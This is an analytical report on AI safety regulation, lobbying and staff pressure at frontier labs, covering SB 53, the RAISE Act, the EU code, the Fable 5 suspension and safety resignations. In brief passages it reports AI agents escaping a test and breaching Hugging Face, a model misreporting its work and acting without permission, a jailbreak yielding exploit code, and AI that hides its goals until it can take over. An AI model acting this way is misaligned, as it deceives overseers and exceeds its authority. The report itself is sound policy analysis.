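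California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025, a year after he vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047 (Goodwin, 2025). The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The incident must involve a model that helps to make weapons of mass destruction, commits serious crimes without human oversight, or evades its developer's control. Its main duties apply to developers that have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

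These companies must explain how they decide whether a model is dangerous and what they do if it is. They must also send California a summary, normally every three months, of the risks from using their models internally. These summaries cover dangers customers can't see, such as an unreleased model getting around its developer's controls.

But SB 53 lets developers choose their own danger thresholds. It penalises a developer for breaking its published framework, so a developer can reduce its risk of penalties by promising less. A developer can also weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

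The reporting duty has gaps too. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury. Otherwise, a developer must report a model that uses deception to get around the developer's controls only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. OpenAI's breach of Hugging Face injured nobody, and lawyers could argue either way about whether it meets the other conditions. OpenAI was testing the models' hacking skills, not their willingness to escape.

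The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* copies most of this and adds a developer-funded oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services. That office may matter more than the fines, because it can write further rules. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that these could include additional reporting requirements.

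Federal action could still weaken both state laws. Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes a December 2025 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that interfere with a "minimally burdensome national standard". By its own terms, SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it.

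#### The European code

The EU's AI Act imposes obligations on every company that sells the most advanced models in Europe. Companies can choose to meet those obligations by following the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). Those that sign it promise to develop, release or use a model only if they have found its risks acceptable, with a margin for error. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists four risks that signatories must always assess: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

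Signatories set their own standard of acceptable risk, as in California, but they must justify it in detail to the AI Office before launch and, in most cases, let independent evaluators test the model. If the office isn't satisfied, it has stronger remedies than any American state. In *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* (2026), the European Commission says it can order a company to reduce a risk, restrict sales or recall a model. It also calls technical discussions with companies its "first tool of choice", so heavy fines are unlikely to come first.

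The European fines are far larger than the American ones. California's maximum for one violation is $1 million, which Anthropic takes in about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate. For a company with those sales, the European maximum that the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) gives for these violations would be about $2 billion, roughly 2,000 times California's.

#### Money for alignment research

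None of the three rules requires a company to spend a particular amount on alignment research. SB 53 and the RAISE Act don't require any such research. A developer could comply by testing its models, describing the results honestly and following a modest framework.

The European code comes closer to requiring investment in alignment. Its introductory clauses say that assessing and reducing these risks deserves significant investment and that companies should be encouraged to advance the science of safety. Its commitments tell a company's management to check whether the people responsible for these risks have enough staff, money and computing power. A company that couldn't show that its next model would stay under control would also have to find a way to control it or not proceed. That could force an indifferent leader to pay for alignment research, but only if the AI Office rejected weak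 justifications.

### Signs that the rules have changed behaviour

The Future of Life Institute found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published fuller safety frameworks as the American and European deadlines approached. The timing suggests that the laws had some influence, especially on xAI, since the institute found little other safety work there.

It may do little more than that. The institute complains that the new frameworks sometimes lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear authority to stop a launch. Four of the five companies had also weakened their promises to pause. A law that penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks gives their lawyers a reason to remove firm promises. This was probably a minor consideration next to competition, since the fines were $1 million and OpenAI made its change before SB 53 became law.

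The Chinese developers are better evidence that rules can work without help from leaders. The institute's reviewers credit the ratings of Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and DeepSeek largely to China's regulations rather than to the companies' initiative. Z.ai and Alibaba each got a C− for current harms, better than Meta's grade, but all three Chinese companies got an F for existential safety. Regulation seems to have raised standards mainly for the harms it covers. One reviewer called it "complete passivity" to leave the control of highly advanced AI entirely to government guidance.

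Mistral is a counterexample, since it is based in the EU and came last. It had signed the European code, as had Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. Meta came fourth and had refused to sign, citing "legal uncertainties" in a statement that ITPro reported. Signing the code is therefore a poor guide to a company's safety record.

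But the index can't show whether European enforcement works, because its evidence ends two months before the Commission could fine anyone. The code also requires companies to show their frameworks to the AI Office, not to publish them in full, so Mistral may have done unpublished work that the reviewers couldn't credit. A better test will be whether Mistral's grades improve now that the Commission can fine it.

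### The suspension of Fable 5

In the clearest case of a government holding back a model, an American official used a law that has nothing to do with AI safety. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, together with Mythos 5, a version for selected cybersecurity partners that had fewer safeguards. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality quickly enough, so it shut both models down for everyone.

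The government cited national security. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the order followed a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way around the model's safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Anthropic says weaker models already on sale could do the same. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), written on the day of the order, argued that applying this standard to everyone would essentially stop all new launches.

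Outsiders can't easily judge who was right, because the government published neither the order nor its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) concludes that the legal basis was most likely a 2018 export control law. The Commerce Department regularly uses that law to send private letters restricting computer chip sales to China, but it had never before used it on this scale for an AI model.

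The department lifted the controls on 30 June, after 18 days, and customers got Fable 5 back the next day. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though it also blocked harmless requests more often. Anthropic promised to give the government earlier access to its most capable models, staff to help test them, and a significant amount of computing power for testing and research.

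Anthropic obeyed the order regardless of Amodei's opinion of it. According to *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026), he had reportedly resisted an earlier request to withdraw Fable 5 voluntarily. A leader indifferent to human survival would also have had to comply. The potential loss was also much larger than a state fine. If the suspension cost Anthropic 5% of its sales for 18 days, it lost about $115 million, based on second-quarter revenue of roughly $11.6 billion.

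But the order did much less for alignment. The government was worried about people misusing the model, not about the model escaping human control. When Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke of ensuring "alignment", he meant agreement with the US government. The new filter stops certain requests from reaching the model but doesn't change what the model would do with more power.

It's also unclear what a company should do to avoid such an order. The Pentagon had been in a dispute with Anthropic since February, and Just Security reports speculation that officials singled the company out. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI later that month to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of approved customers, so Anthropic was not the only target. But if companies think that good relations with officials protect them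 better than careful testing does, they will invest in good relations. Anthropic wants the government to have the power to block unsafe models, under a published process based on technical evidence.

### Making companies pay for near misses

Courts could put pressure on developers without waiting for a regulator, but they can't award damages after extinction. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, proposed a way around this in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). When an AI causes limited harm that could easily have been far worse, the court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer took.

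If agents broke into a hospital's computers, for example, ordinary damages would cover the repairs and any injuries. Under Weil's proposal, the court would add punitive damages based on how likely it was that such agents would cause a disaster too large for anyone to compensate. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, but Weil would drop that condition. He would also hold developers liable for some harms even if they had taken reasonable care, and require them to carry insurance.

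In the worked example, damages for near misses could replace a leader's concern for humanity. Suppose a developer that spends nothing on safety has a 5% chance of causing extinction and a 10% chance of a near miss, and safety research reduces both at the same rate. The rest of humanity would lose $1,900 billion in an extinction, so the expected loss is 5% of that, or $95 billion. Because a near miss has a 10% chance of happening, a court would have to award $950 billion after one to make the developer pay $95 billion on average. The indifferent leader would then spend $7.8 billion on safety, the same amount as the caring one.

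An award of $950 billion is close to the $965 billion at which investors valued Anthropic in May 2026. If the company could pay only $300 billion, the indifferent leader would spend $5.7 billion and leave a 0.3% chance of extinction, still much lower than the 2% chance without the damages. Insurance could raise the amount available, but probably not to $950 billion.

Courts would find the proposal hard to apply. A jury would have to estimate the probability of a disaster that didn't happen, and experts' estimates of AI risk differ by a factor of a hundred or more. The US Supreme Court said in 2003 that punitive damages more than nine times the ordinary damages will rarely be constitutional, so a near miss that did $10 million of damage would usually lead to at most $90 million in punitive damages.

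The proposal also depends on dangerous systems giving some warning. An AI that behaved well until it was powerful enough to take over would cause no near misses, so the threat of damages would give a company little reason to look for that kind of deception. The threat would work better against careless security or agents that take resources they weren't given.

Legislators have moved away from liability. California's SB 1047 would have made developers liable for certain harms, but the senator who wrote it summed up a later bill, SB 53, as "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. Victims can still sue under ordinary law, as the families in the chatbot cases have done.

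### Lobbying over the rules

The main weakness of relying on law to make up for a leader's indifference is that a leader who objects to a rule can use money, expertise and access to politicians to try to change it.

California and New York both weakened their laws before they took effect. SB 1047 had included annual outside audits and fines of up to 10% of the cost of a model's computing power for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. In mid-2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained that SB 53 would require audits from 2030, but the final law requires none. In New York, legislators first removed an audit requirement from the RAISE Act, and later changes cut its maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York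 Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. New York also dropped a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

Andrews, writing for a privacy professionals' association, attributes the New York changes to pressure from the technology industry. Governor Kathy Hochul's stated reason was that the bill imposed broad duties without being specific enough, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Both explanations could be true. The changes removed much of what would have most restrained a leader indifferent to human survival, since outside auditors and large fines don't depend on the company's goodwill.

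Developers lobbied in different directions. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked him to treat companies as compliant with California's rules if they had accepted similar federal or European ones. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen's investment firm backed Leading the Future, a political fund that started in 2025 with more than $100 million and chose Alex Bores, the RAISE Act's sponsor, as its first target. Anthropic gave $20 million to an opposing group in February 2026.

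These sums are small compared with what a strict law could cost. If a month's delay cost one large company $280 million, as in the earlier estimate for Anthropic, a $100 million campaign could pay for itself by preventing one such delay. The financial calculation is the same whether or not a leader cares about humanity, but a leader who does care also has something to lose if the campaign succeeds.

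Musk's record is hard to reconcile with the idea that indifference to human survival explains who opposes regulation. He supported SB 1047 in 2024, when OpenAI and Meta opposed it, yet xAI has one of the worst safety records in the index. Commercial interests and beliefs about the danger explain the companies' positions at least as well as indifference does. Leaders who care about human survival may also fight a law because they think it would give China the lead. The Future of Life Institute says that at Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI, leaders' reassuring statements don't match their companies' conduct and positions on legislation, but any of these causes could explain the mismatch.

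Gan's model suggests that some indifferent leaders should want regulation, because the profit-seeking developers in the model all do better under a common rule. A leader who accepted that reasoning might lobby for a strict law as long as it bound every rival, but one who welcomed replacement by any capable AI would have no such reason to lobby.

Anthropic's draft of a federal law shows how hard it is to infer a developer's motives from its lobbying. Politico published the confidential bill in October 2026, after the company circulated it in Congress. According to The Next Web, safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill under discussion. It would let evaluators work without a licence and would require the government to prove in court that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk before blocking it. It would also override some state laws, though Anthropic said this wording was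 too imprecise and that the company would rewrite it.

The court requirement would fit Anthropic's complaint about the Fable 5 order, which came without a detailed explanation and might well have failed such a test. But the requirement would also make it hard to stop a model that experts only suspected of hiding its goals. By the time the government could prove imminent danger, it might be too late to act. A company could propose this rule either to protect itself from arbitrary officials or to avoid strict oversight.

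## Staff and safety teams as pressures toward safety

The people who train and test a model usually learn of its dangers before officials or customers do. They are also hard to replace, so even a leader who doesn't share their worries has a reason to listen to them.

### How researchers put pressure on a leader

Skilled AI researchers are scarce enough that companies win them back from one another in groups. In January, Fortune (2026) reported that three founding team members of Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up run by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, were returning to OpenAI.

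A researcher who thinks their company is careless can leave, which deprives it of their work and may put off recruits. They can stay and argue, which may change a launch without anybody outside noticing, although managers can overrule them. They can also speak to outsiders, which may alarm customers and legislators, but they could lose their job. The economist Albert Hirschman pointed out in 1970 that leaving can undermine arguing, because the people who care most about quality are often the first to go.

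In the earlier worked example without product losses, an indifferent leader spent $1.8 billion on safety. Suppose that a company that spent nothing on safety would also face a 30% chance of a walkout that costs it $50 billion, and that safety spending reduces this chance at the same rate as the chance of extinction. The indifferent leader would then spend $4.6 billion, and the chance of extinction would fall from 2% to 0.5%. The caring leader's budget would rise only from $7.8 billion to $8.1 billion.

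Staff can also give a developer a reason to do work that customers wouldn't pay for, such as testing unreleased models for deception. An alignment researcher may refuse to work for a developer that has no good test for it. But the threat of a walkout raises safety spending only if staff would leave over too little safety. If they would leave over lost growth, the threat pushes the leader to spend less on safety.

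### OpenAI's staff in 2023 and 2024

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to follow him to Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, a director who had voted for the dismissal, also signed. Altman returned within five days. Three directors who focused on the safety of AGI lost their seats, according to Fortune (2024).

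OpenAI's staff had enough power to reverse the board's dismissal of the chief executive, which the board had the legal right to make. This doesn't mean they opposed safety, because the board had told them almost nothing about its reasons, many feared that the company would collapse, and a planned share sale would have let them sell shares at a price that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. Their threat to leave worked because nearly all of them made it at once and Microsoft had offered them jobs. It also exposed a weakness in OpenAI's nonprofit control, since the board may be unable to use its legal power to dismiss a leader if the staff side with that leader.

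Safety researchers had much less effect when they left in 2024. Jan Leike, who resigned that May along with Sutskever, said he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about the company's priorities before reaching a breaking point (Fortune, 2024). The Decoder counted at least seven people working on AGI safety who had gone since the previous November, amid a reported loss of trust in Altman. OpenAI had dismissed two of them over alleged leaks. Fortune (2024) reported that about half of the company's safety-focused staff had left by August. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the seven, described a "chilling effect" on colleagues who wanted to publish research on the risks of AGI.

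OpenAI changed some procedures afterwards. Less than two weeks after Leike left, its board formed a Safety and Security Committee, which OpenAI (2024) said would make recommendations to the full board on critical safety decisions. Altman was at first one of its four leaders, even though Leike had just complained about the leadership's priorities, but he left the committee that September. The committee now has final authority over releases of new models, according to Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board*. Within a week of a Vox exposé, OpenAI also dropped exit agreements that let it cancel former employees' vested shares if they criticised the company.

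OpenAI dissolved the Superalignment team rather than giving it the computing power it had asked for. Because people left a few at a time, the company had months to replace them or manage without them. Leike and John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, went to Anthropic, and Sutskever started his own company, so the departures may have strengthened OpenAI's rivals more than they restrained OpenAI.

### Resignations from Anthropic

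A public resignation puts more pressure on a company if the person leaving makes a specific accusation. Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's Safeguards Research Team, resigned early in 2026 with a letter that warned of a world "in peril" but gave Anthropic little specific to answer. Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter* describes the letter as laden with poetry.

On 8 September, Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years as a researcher at OpenAI and then Anthropic, wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "gambling with our lives". According to The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, he objected that their safety work was inadequate for the pressure it was under, though he did not call it fake. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, so Anthropic lost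 someone who made its models more capable, not a member of its safety team.

Coxon left Anthropic two months before any of his shares vested, according to Axios' *Scoop: Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* (2026), so critics could hardly accuse him of talking up the company's value for his own gain. His post drew over 115 million views. Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, who both lead safety teams at Anthropic, publicly supported some of his claims while still working there. Hubinger added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence (Fortune, 2026). Axios notes that many people took Coxon's post for either a blunder or fear marketing ahead of the company's share sale. Senator Bernie Sanders, who had proposed a ban on superintelligence, arranged a briefing for other senators the following week.

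That October, Anthropic gave outside evaluators more access, and by the end of November it had delayed training its next model. It's hard to credit Coxon with either change, because the Hugging Face breach had already made outside investigation urgent for the whole industry, and Anthropic had its own reports of models hacking real systems. The company has not published figures showing whether its alignment researchers got more money or chips after he left.

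Joe Benton, who left Anthropic's safety team about two weeks before Coxon resigned, blamed underinvestment in safety on competition rather than on the values of anyone in charge. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that every frontier company underinvests because falling behind would hurt it too much. He thinks the technical means to slow progress could be built, but that companies that agreed to slow down together would risk breaking competition law. He also thinks politicians won't act while they can't see what happens inside the companies, so he was joining METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI companies' systems.

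### A cancelled launch at OpenAI

The best case for raising safety concerns from inside a company comes from OpenAI. On 28 September it cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Zeff (2026), in *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*, reported that OpenAI's own researchers had raised safety concerns about the model during internal testing. It was better than its predecessors at finishing difficult tasks without help, but less honest about what it had done. It also continued without asking permission and sometimes turned to outside tools that might be unsafe. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reported that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company wanted development to be safe both internally and for users.

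OpenAI's decision to scrap Astra 6.1 cost it several weeks of sales but not the underlying work. It said it would build later versions on the same base model, and it released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, also points out that the decision came a day before OpenAI's developer conference and that some users promised to switch to Anthropic.

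Staff pressure could have produced this result without changing the leader's values. A model that lies about its work and exceeds its instructions is a bad product, and the company had just apologised for agents hacking its neighbours, so it had good reason to avoid another scandal. An indifferent leader might also have cancelled the model. The researchers contributed by finding the problem and reporting it before customers did, which only people inside the company could have done.

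### The dismissal of three safety researchers

Three days later the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, whom it later identified as Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. OpenAI first said they had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Parts Ways With Three Safety Researchers Over Alleged Leak, WSJ Reports* (2026). On 9 October the company added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

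The researchers gave a different account in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups and in posts on X. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told the problem was how he had communicated with METR. OpenAI had brought METR in to investigate the Hugging Face breach, and Korbak said talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems open to monitoring and, according to the letter, took care to remove sensitive details from what he shared. He believes OpenAI dismissed all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

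Both accounts could be partly true, since someone can break a confidentiality rule while doing useful safety work. Joshua Achiam, OpenAI's chief futurist until July, took a position between them. In remarks reported in 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026), he said that safety researchers should not have unlimited freedom to disclose technical secrets, but that it matters a great deal what kind of information OpenAI accuses them of mishandling. OpenAI hasn't made that public. It would also help to know whether the company dismisses people for similar breaches involving information unrelated to safety.

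A similar dispute arose in February, when the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had fired a senior safety executive after she opposed plans for erotic content in ChatGPT. OpenAI said she had discriminated against a male colleague, an accusation she called "absolutely false", according to KFGO. Outsiders can rarely tell who is right in such cases, which makes dismissal a powerful deterrent whatever the company's motive. Employees will probably talk to evaluators less if they don't know which conversations could end their careers. Korbak, Balesni and Wang wrote that they feared OpenAI's communication about their dismissals had already discouraged open disagreement.

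#### What outside evaluators can now see

The three researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let independent safety monitors into the company. In mid-November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes its own findings, though OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays. Anthropic had announced its own arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators*. It gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's, and could require narrow redactions to their reports but not otherwise veto them.

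These agreements are the most substantial change in procedure since the autumn's disputes. OpenAI had made its promise before it dismissed the researchers, so the researchers can claim at most that they made it harder to break. The agreements may still give staff more influence, because an evaluator inside the company can hear a concern and publish it without an employee risking their job. But a critical report can't stop a launch by itself, and a leader who tired of the evaluators might not renew their access.

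### David Robinson's complaint about culture

David Robinson resigned from OpenAI in an essay for *The Atlantic* on 3 October. In his three and a half years there, he had led the drafting of its current policy on catastrophic risks and overseen the safety reports for 12 launches. He criticized the company's habits rather than its rules. OpenAI releases models, looks for problems and then improves its safeguards, and Robinson argued that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" that grow as the systems become more capable (Bot Mutiny, *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'*, 2026). He wants AI companies to operate more like nuclear plants (Constantin, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*, 2026).

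OpenAI replied that it continues to strengthen its safety and security practices, but it announced no change to its launch policy. The company had cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra only days before, which shows that it could act on a warning before release. Robinson's objection still applies to faults that testing misses, and the agents behind the Hugging Face breach escaped during a test.

OpenAI had also reorganised the work he helped to design. In August it dissolved its Preparedness team, which monitored catastrophic risks, and gave its duties to other groups, according to the OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026). Spreading safety work across a company can bring it closer to the people building models, but it can also leave nobody with enough standing to object on behalf of the whole team.

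### Paul Christiano joins OpenAI's board

On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, Christiano announced that he was joining what Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) called OpenAI's "nonprofit safety team". His post is more powerful than that description suggests, because the OpenAI Foundation appointed him to its board and to the Safety and Security Committee, and made him a non-voting observer on the operating company's board. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021.

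He took the position while warning of a "meaningful risk" that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI very soon. He said the industry, including OpenAI, was not on course to make that risk acceptable. As a director, he has less to fear from saying this than an employee would, because Altman is not his manager. He also sits on the committee that can refuse a release.

Nobody has publicly linked a particular decision to Christiano's arrival. OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra less than three weeks later, but the reports credit its internal researchers. A harder test would come if the committee wanted to block a model that Altman wanted to launch. The events of 2023 suggest that the committee would need the staff's support as well as the authority to block the launch.

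### Should safety-minded staff leave?

In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Yoshua Bengio (2026), whose research helped make modern AI possible, argues that the companies' safety work is not slowing a dangerous race enough, because it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of shipping the next model. He also warns that people inside the companies can deceive themselves, as he once did. For years he told himself that any catastrophic risk was remote and that somebody else would find a solution, which let him carry on with work he loved.

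He grants that employees have real reasons to stay, especially their access to information and resources. He is also recruiting for his nonprofit, LawZero, which is trying to build AI that is safe by design. He reports that Canada and Germany have just committed more than $200 million to it. Recruiting gives him an interest in whether employees leave, but it also makes leaving easier for those who would otherwise have to give up their research.

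The main objection to safety staff resigning is that the company would carry on without them. Benton describes former colleagues who feel that if they stop, less conscientious people will take their places, and that if they continue, they may take part in enormous harm. If the researchers who tested GPT-6.1 Astra had left in August, OpenAI might have released it. However, being patient did not get computing power for the safety staff who stayed at OpenAI through 2023 and early 2024.

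The pressure a resignation puts on a leader depends on the job of the person leaving. When someone who makes models more capable resigns, as Coxon did, any leader feels the loss, and the safety team is no weaker. When an alignment researcher resigns, a leader who fears extinction loses work they value, but an indifferent leader misses only the part of that work that improves the product. A safety researcher's resignation therefore puts the least pressure on indifferent leaders, who need it most. Bengio's advice suits worried people on capability teams better than those who test models before launch.

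Threatening to resign might achieve more than resigning, because a company has little left to lose from someone who has already gone. Fortune (2026) reported that Coxon asked researchers at AI companies to "call for different conditions", which they can do without quitting. OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 how much a joint demand can achieve. Safety researchers would find it harder to organise one, since they are a minority and work for competing companies. Coxon told *Time* about another obstacle, in a passage that Bengio quotes. Many colleagues had accepted that the race would happen anyway and were keeping their heads down, trying to make their own work as safe as possible.

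### Who works there and what they own

A leader can reduce staff pressure by choosing whom to hire. People who find the company reckless are also less likely to apply, and each resignation over safety leaves the workforce a little less worried on average, even if nobody changes their mind. If a company routinely fires people who raise safety concerns, as Devin Kim says happened to him at xAI, its remaining employees may all seem content.

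Shares give staff a reason to want growth. If an employee owns $5 million of stock and a safety pause would cut the price by 5%, the pause would cost them $250,000. Leaving before shares vest can cost far more, and few people will do what Coxon did. But once employees can sell their shares, they can afford to resign. After Robinson's essay, one commenter proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company for reasons of conscience should disclose how much stock they hold and have sold. A person's wealth might explain when they speak up, but their warning could still be true.

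Staff may also share the leader's view of succession. If Critch's estimates are roughly right, most AI professionals do not accept human extinction, so an indifferent leader's employees would usually care more about humanity than the leader does. But people who accept replacement may cluster at particular companies, or in the teams that matter most. An alignment team of total utilitarians might push hard for research on a good successor but not object when the leader cut work that protected only humans.

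Automation could weaken staff pressure even where employees disagree with the leader. As AI takes over research as well as coding, a leader will have less to fear from a walkout, and fewer people will be in a position to notice problems.
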